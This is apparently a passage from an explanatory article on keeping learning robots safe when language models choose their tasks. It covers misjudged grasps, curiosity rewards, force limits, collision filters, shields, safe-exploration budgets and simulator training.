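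A model can also see an object correctly but misjudge what the robot can do with it. In one test, Jindal and colleagues told models that the robot's gripper was a simple clamp and that it couldn't lift anything that would rotate out of its grip. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all chose unsafe places to hold the object. The same mistake with a full saucepan of hot soup could cause a spill during a task that sounded routine.

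In another test, a Google robotics model had to point to objects its gripper could touch, avoiding anything hot from friction. It identified a smoking section of rope as the part to avoid, then pointed to it. It had apparently misinterpreted the task as finding objects that broke the rule.

Some instructions sound harmless but can be dangerous to carry out. In *Defining and Evaluating Physical Safety for Large Language Models*, Tang, Chen and Ho (2024) give the example of telling a drone to take off, fly above a car and land. The drone might land on the car. Adding safety examples to the prompt raised GPT-3.5-turbo's collision-avoidance score from 13.66% to 95.05% in simulation, but the model still had trouble with unintentionally dangerous instructions. The models they tested are now several generations old.

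### Interesting tasks, uncertain movements

An engineer could have a language model choose the task and then reward the robot for trying movements whose results are uncertain. SENSEI's reward already combines interest and uncertainty similarly. Suppose the task is to put the mug on the shelf, and the robot has practised lifting it slowly but has never tried a fast swing. Its predictive models give similar predictions for the slow lift and differing ones for the swing, so the robot gets a larger bonus for the swing.

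The language model cannot rule out either movement, because both fit the words "put the mug on the shelf". Even a model that judged images might not distinguish them, since a photograph of the mug on the shelf looks the same either way. This kind of robot no longer has a reason to choose the knife over the sponge, but it still has a reason to try unfamiliar movements, some of which will be fast or forceful.

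The curiosity bonus should shrink as the robot learns what a fast swing does, but the robot has to swing the mug fast to learn this. Curiosity's older pull toward hazards remains only where a robot learns its movements through a curiosity reward, and many robots with language-model proposers don't. AutoRT's picking program had no reward for uncertainty, and RATs moves the arm by writing code.

### Where safeguards act

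Engineers can intervene before the robot starts a task, while it moves, or when a person sees something going wrong.

| Safeguard | When it acts | What it can prevent | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task exclusion | Before the task starts | Picking up a knife at all | A rough movement during a permitted task |
| Force and speed limits | Throughout each movement | Hard impacts | Cuts and burns from gentle contact |
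| Collision filter | Before each small movement | Hitting obstacles that the robot detects | Obstacles it doesn't detect |
| Human intervention | When a person notices a problem | Accidents that nobody planned for | Accidents that happen too quickly |

Force limits can protect a robot while it learns. Stranghöner, Hartmann and colleagues (2025), in *SHaRe-RL*, trained a physical arm to plug in industrial connectors with only 0.2 to 0.4 mm of clearance. Their limit on the arm's force tightens when the arm touches something:

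limit = α(F) × F_max, where α(F) = α_min + (1 − α_min)e^(−F/θ)

F is the contact force the arm measures, F_max is the highest force allowed, α_min is the smallest fraction of F_max the formula can give, and θ controls how quickly the limit falls. In free space, F is zero and the arm can use up to 30 newtons, about the weight of 3 kilograms. During contact, the limit settles at 5 newtons, about the weight of half a kilogram.

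The proof assumes that the measured force equals the force commanded one step earlier, so it doesn't seem to cover the jolt when a fast-moving arm first hits something. A force of 5 newtons is gentle for a connector, but a sharp blade pressed that hard can still cut skin.

Stranghöner and colleagues also limited what the robot had to explore. Fixed programs brought the connector into position, and the robot learned only the final insertion. An operator could take control at any time by holding down a button. Operators did this often at first and less as the robot improved.

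Collision filters check each movement command and change it if it would bring the robot too close to an obstacle. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, built one that covers the whole arm and treats anything in the gripper as part of the arm. This matters when the robot holds a knife, because the blade extends beyond the gripper. On SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated tests, the filter raised a learned policy's collision-avoidance rate from 23.1% to 91.2%, and the policy also completed more tasks.

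A filter can also prevent collisions while leaving the robot unable to do its task. In *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026), a physical arm had to put a sponge in a basket while an obstacle blocked the direct path. The filter kept the arm safe with every training method, but only training on a broader set of human demonstrations restored its success at the task. The filter had presumably pushed the arm into positions that the usual demonstrations didn't cover.

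Some safeguards don't rely on a large model's understanding of the scene. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026), a large model interprets images and instructions, then passes a short list of numbers to a much smaller network that chooses the movement. The small network also receives simple safety measurements, such as distances measured by a laser scanner. Software checks in advance which measurements always lead the small network to a safe choice, whatever numbers the large model sends. In the remaining cases, a backup called a shield checks the small network's choices.

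The shield should protect against collisions even if the large model invents an object. In three simulated settings, robots with the shield never broke their safety rules and did only slightly worse at their tasks. But those rules covered things like collisions and leaving the permitted area, and a laser scanner that measures the distance to a pan can't detect whether the pan is hot.

If distance can't capture a hazard, engineers could describe it to a movement filter in words. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tests such filters. When the filters worked from images, collision rates on the grabbing and wiping tasks ranged from 46% to 72%. The job was easier for filters given the obstacles' exact positions. A model's mistakes about what is in front of it can therefore undermine both the choice of task and the safeguards on movement.

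### Learning within a safety limit

A few researchers have let physical robots explore while measuring whether they stay within a safety limit. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) trained a fast remote-controlled car to reach a goal behind three tyres. People set the task, and the car earned a bonus for driving in ways whose results its model could not predict with confidence. A cautious driving policy, trained in a simulator, could take over.

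Before each movement, the system checks whether

cost so far + pessimistic estimate of future cost < safety budget

The actual formula gives later costs less weight. Suppose the budget is 10 and the car has already used 6. It can try a movement with an estimated future cost of 3, but if the estimate is 5, the cautious policy takes over. The estimate includes a penalty for uncertainty, so uncertainty makes the cautious policy take over sooner on the real track, even though it makes a movement more attractive during planning.

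On average over five training runs, the car stayed within its limit throughout learning and ended up earning about twice the reward of the cautious policy. This is good evidence that a robot can seek uncertainty on real hardware without exceeding a measured safety limit.

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested a similar car but used curiosity more sparingly. They set a minimum amount of uncertainty for each run instead of rewarding uncertainty. If the best route found so far already meets the minimum, the method doesn't push the car toward less familiar ones. They also required each plan to be safe under each of several models of how the car moves, rather than only on average.

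The experiment measured the kinetic energy the car lost in collisions, which reflects how hard it hit things. Over three training runs, the car stayed within its limit, while a version that relied on the average prediction lost more energy in collisions during training. The comparison shows why a robot's uncertainty matters for safety as well as curiosity.

Both limits apply to the expected total cost, so they don't rule out every accident. If an injury counted as a cost of 100 and the limit were 1, the rule would allow an injury in one run out of 100. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) makes the same general point and adds that such limits depend on whether the cost reflects the physical hazard. Collisions with tyres are fairly simple to measure, but in a kitchen someone would also have to assign costs to steam, sharp edges and a hand reaching for the mug.

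The cars also started with useful knowledge from a simulator or recorded driving. Vignola and colleagues argue that without such knowledge, no behaviour can count as safe in advance. Safety layers can also slow learning, particularly early in training, as *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out for one existing method. An engineer who needs varied data quickly therefore has a reason to loosen the limits.

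### Practising in a simulator

A robot can't injure anyone or break anything while it practises in a simulator, whatever the proposer suggests. According to *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025), researchers have mostly tested reinforcement learning for these models in simulation, partly for this reason and partly because the robots need so many attempts.

The danger can return when the robot uses its new skills on real objects. Suppose a simulator represents a knife as a rigid shape but doesn't model cutting. Gripping the blade works as well as gripping the handle, so the robot doesn't learn to prefer the handle. If the simulator also ignores breakage, the robot may learn to set a wine glass down hard because that saves time. Both habits could transfer to a physical arm, even if a person chose every task.

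Real sensors and motors add further errors. Wendl and colleagues trained a car that had delays in its controls and position measurements, which made it harder to control. Safeguards developed in simulation can still be useful on hardware. Corsi and colleagues moved their indoor navigation policy to a physical robot without retraining it and report that the shield transferred too.

A robot could also keep learning after the transfer, which would bring back some of the risk that simulation had removed. *Who Improves the Robot?* describes a method that penalises changes to the parts of a policy that mattered most in simulation. In physical tests, robots adapted while forgetting less, and their average safety costs stayed under control. The paper also argues that a robot should check its safety estimates against current conditions before exploring further, and stop if it can't find a safe trial.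 If its gripper has worn smooth, for example, an old estimate could understate the risk of lifting a glass.
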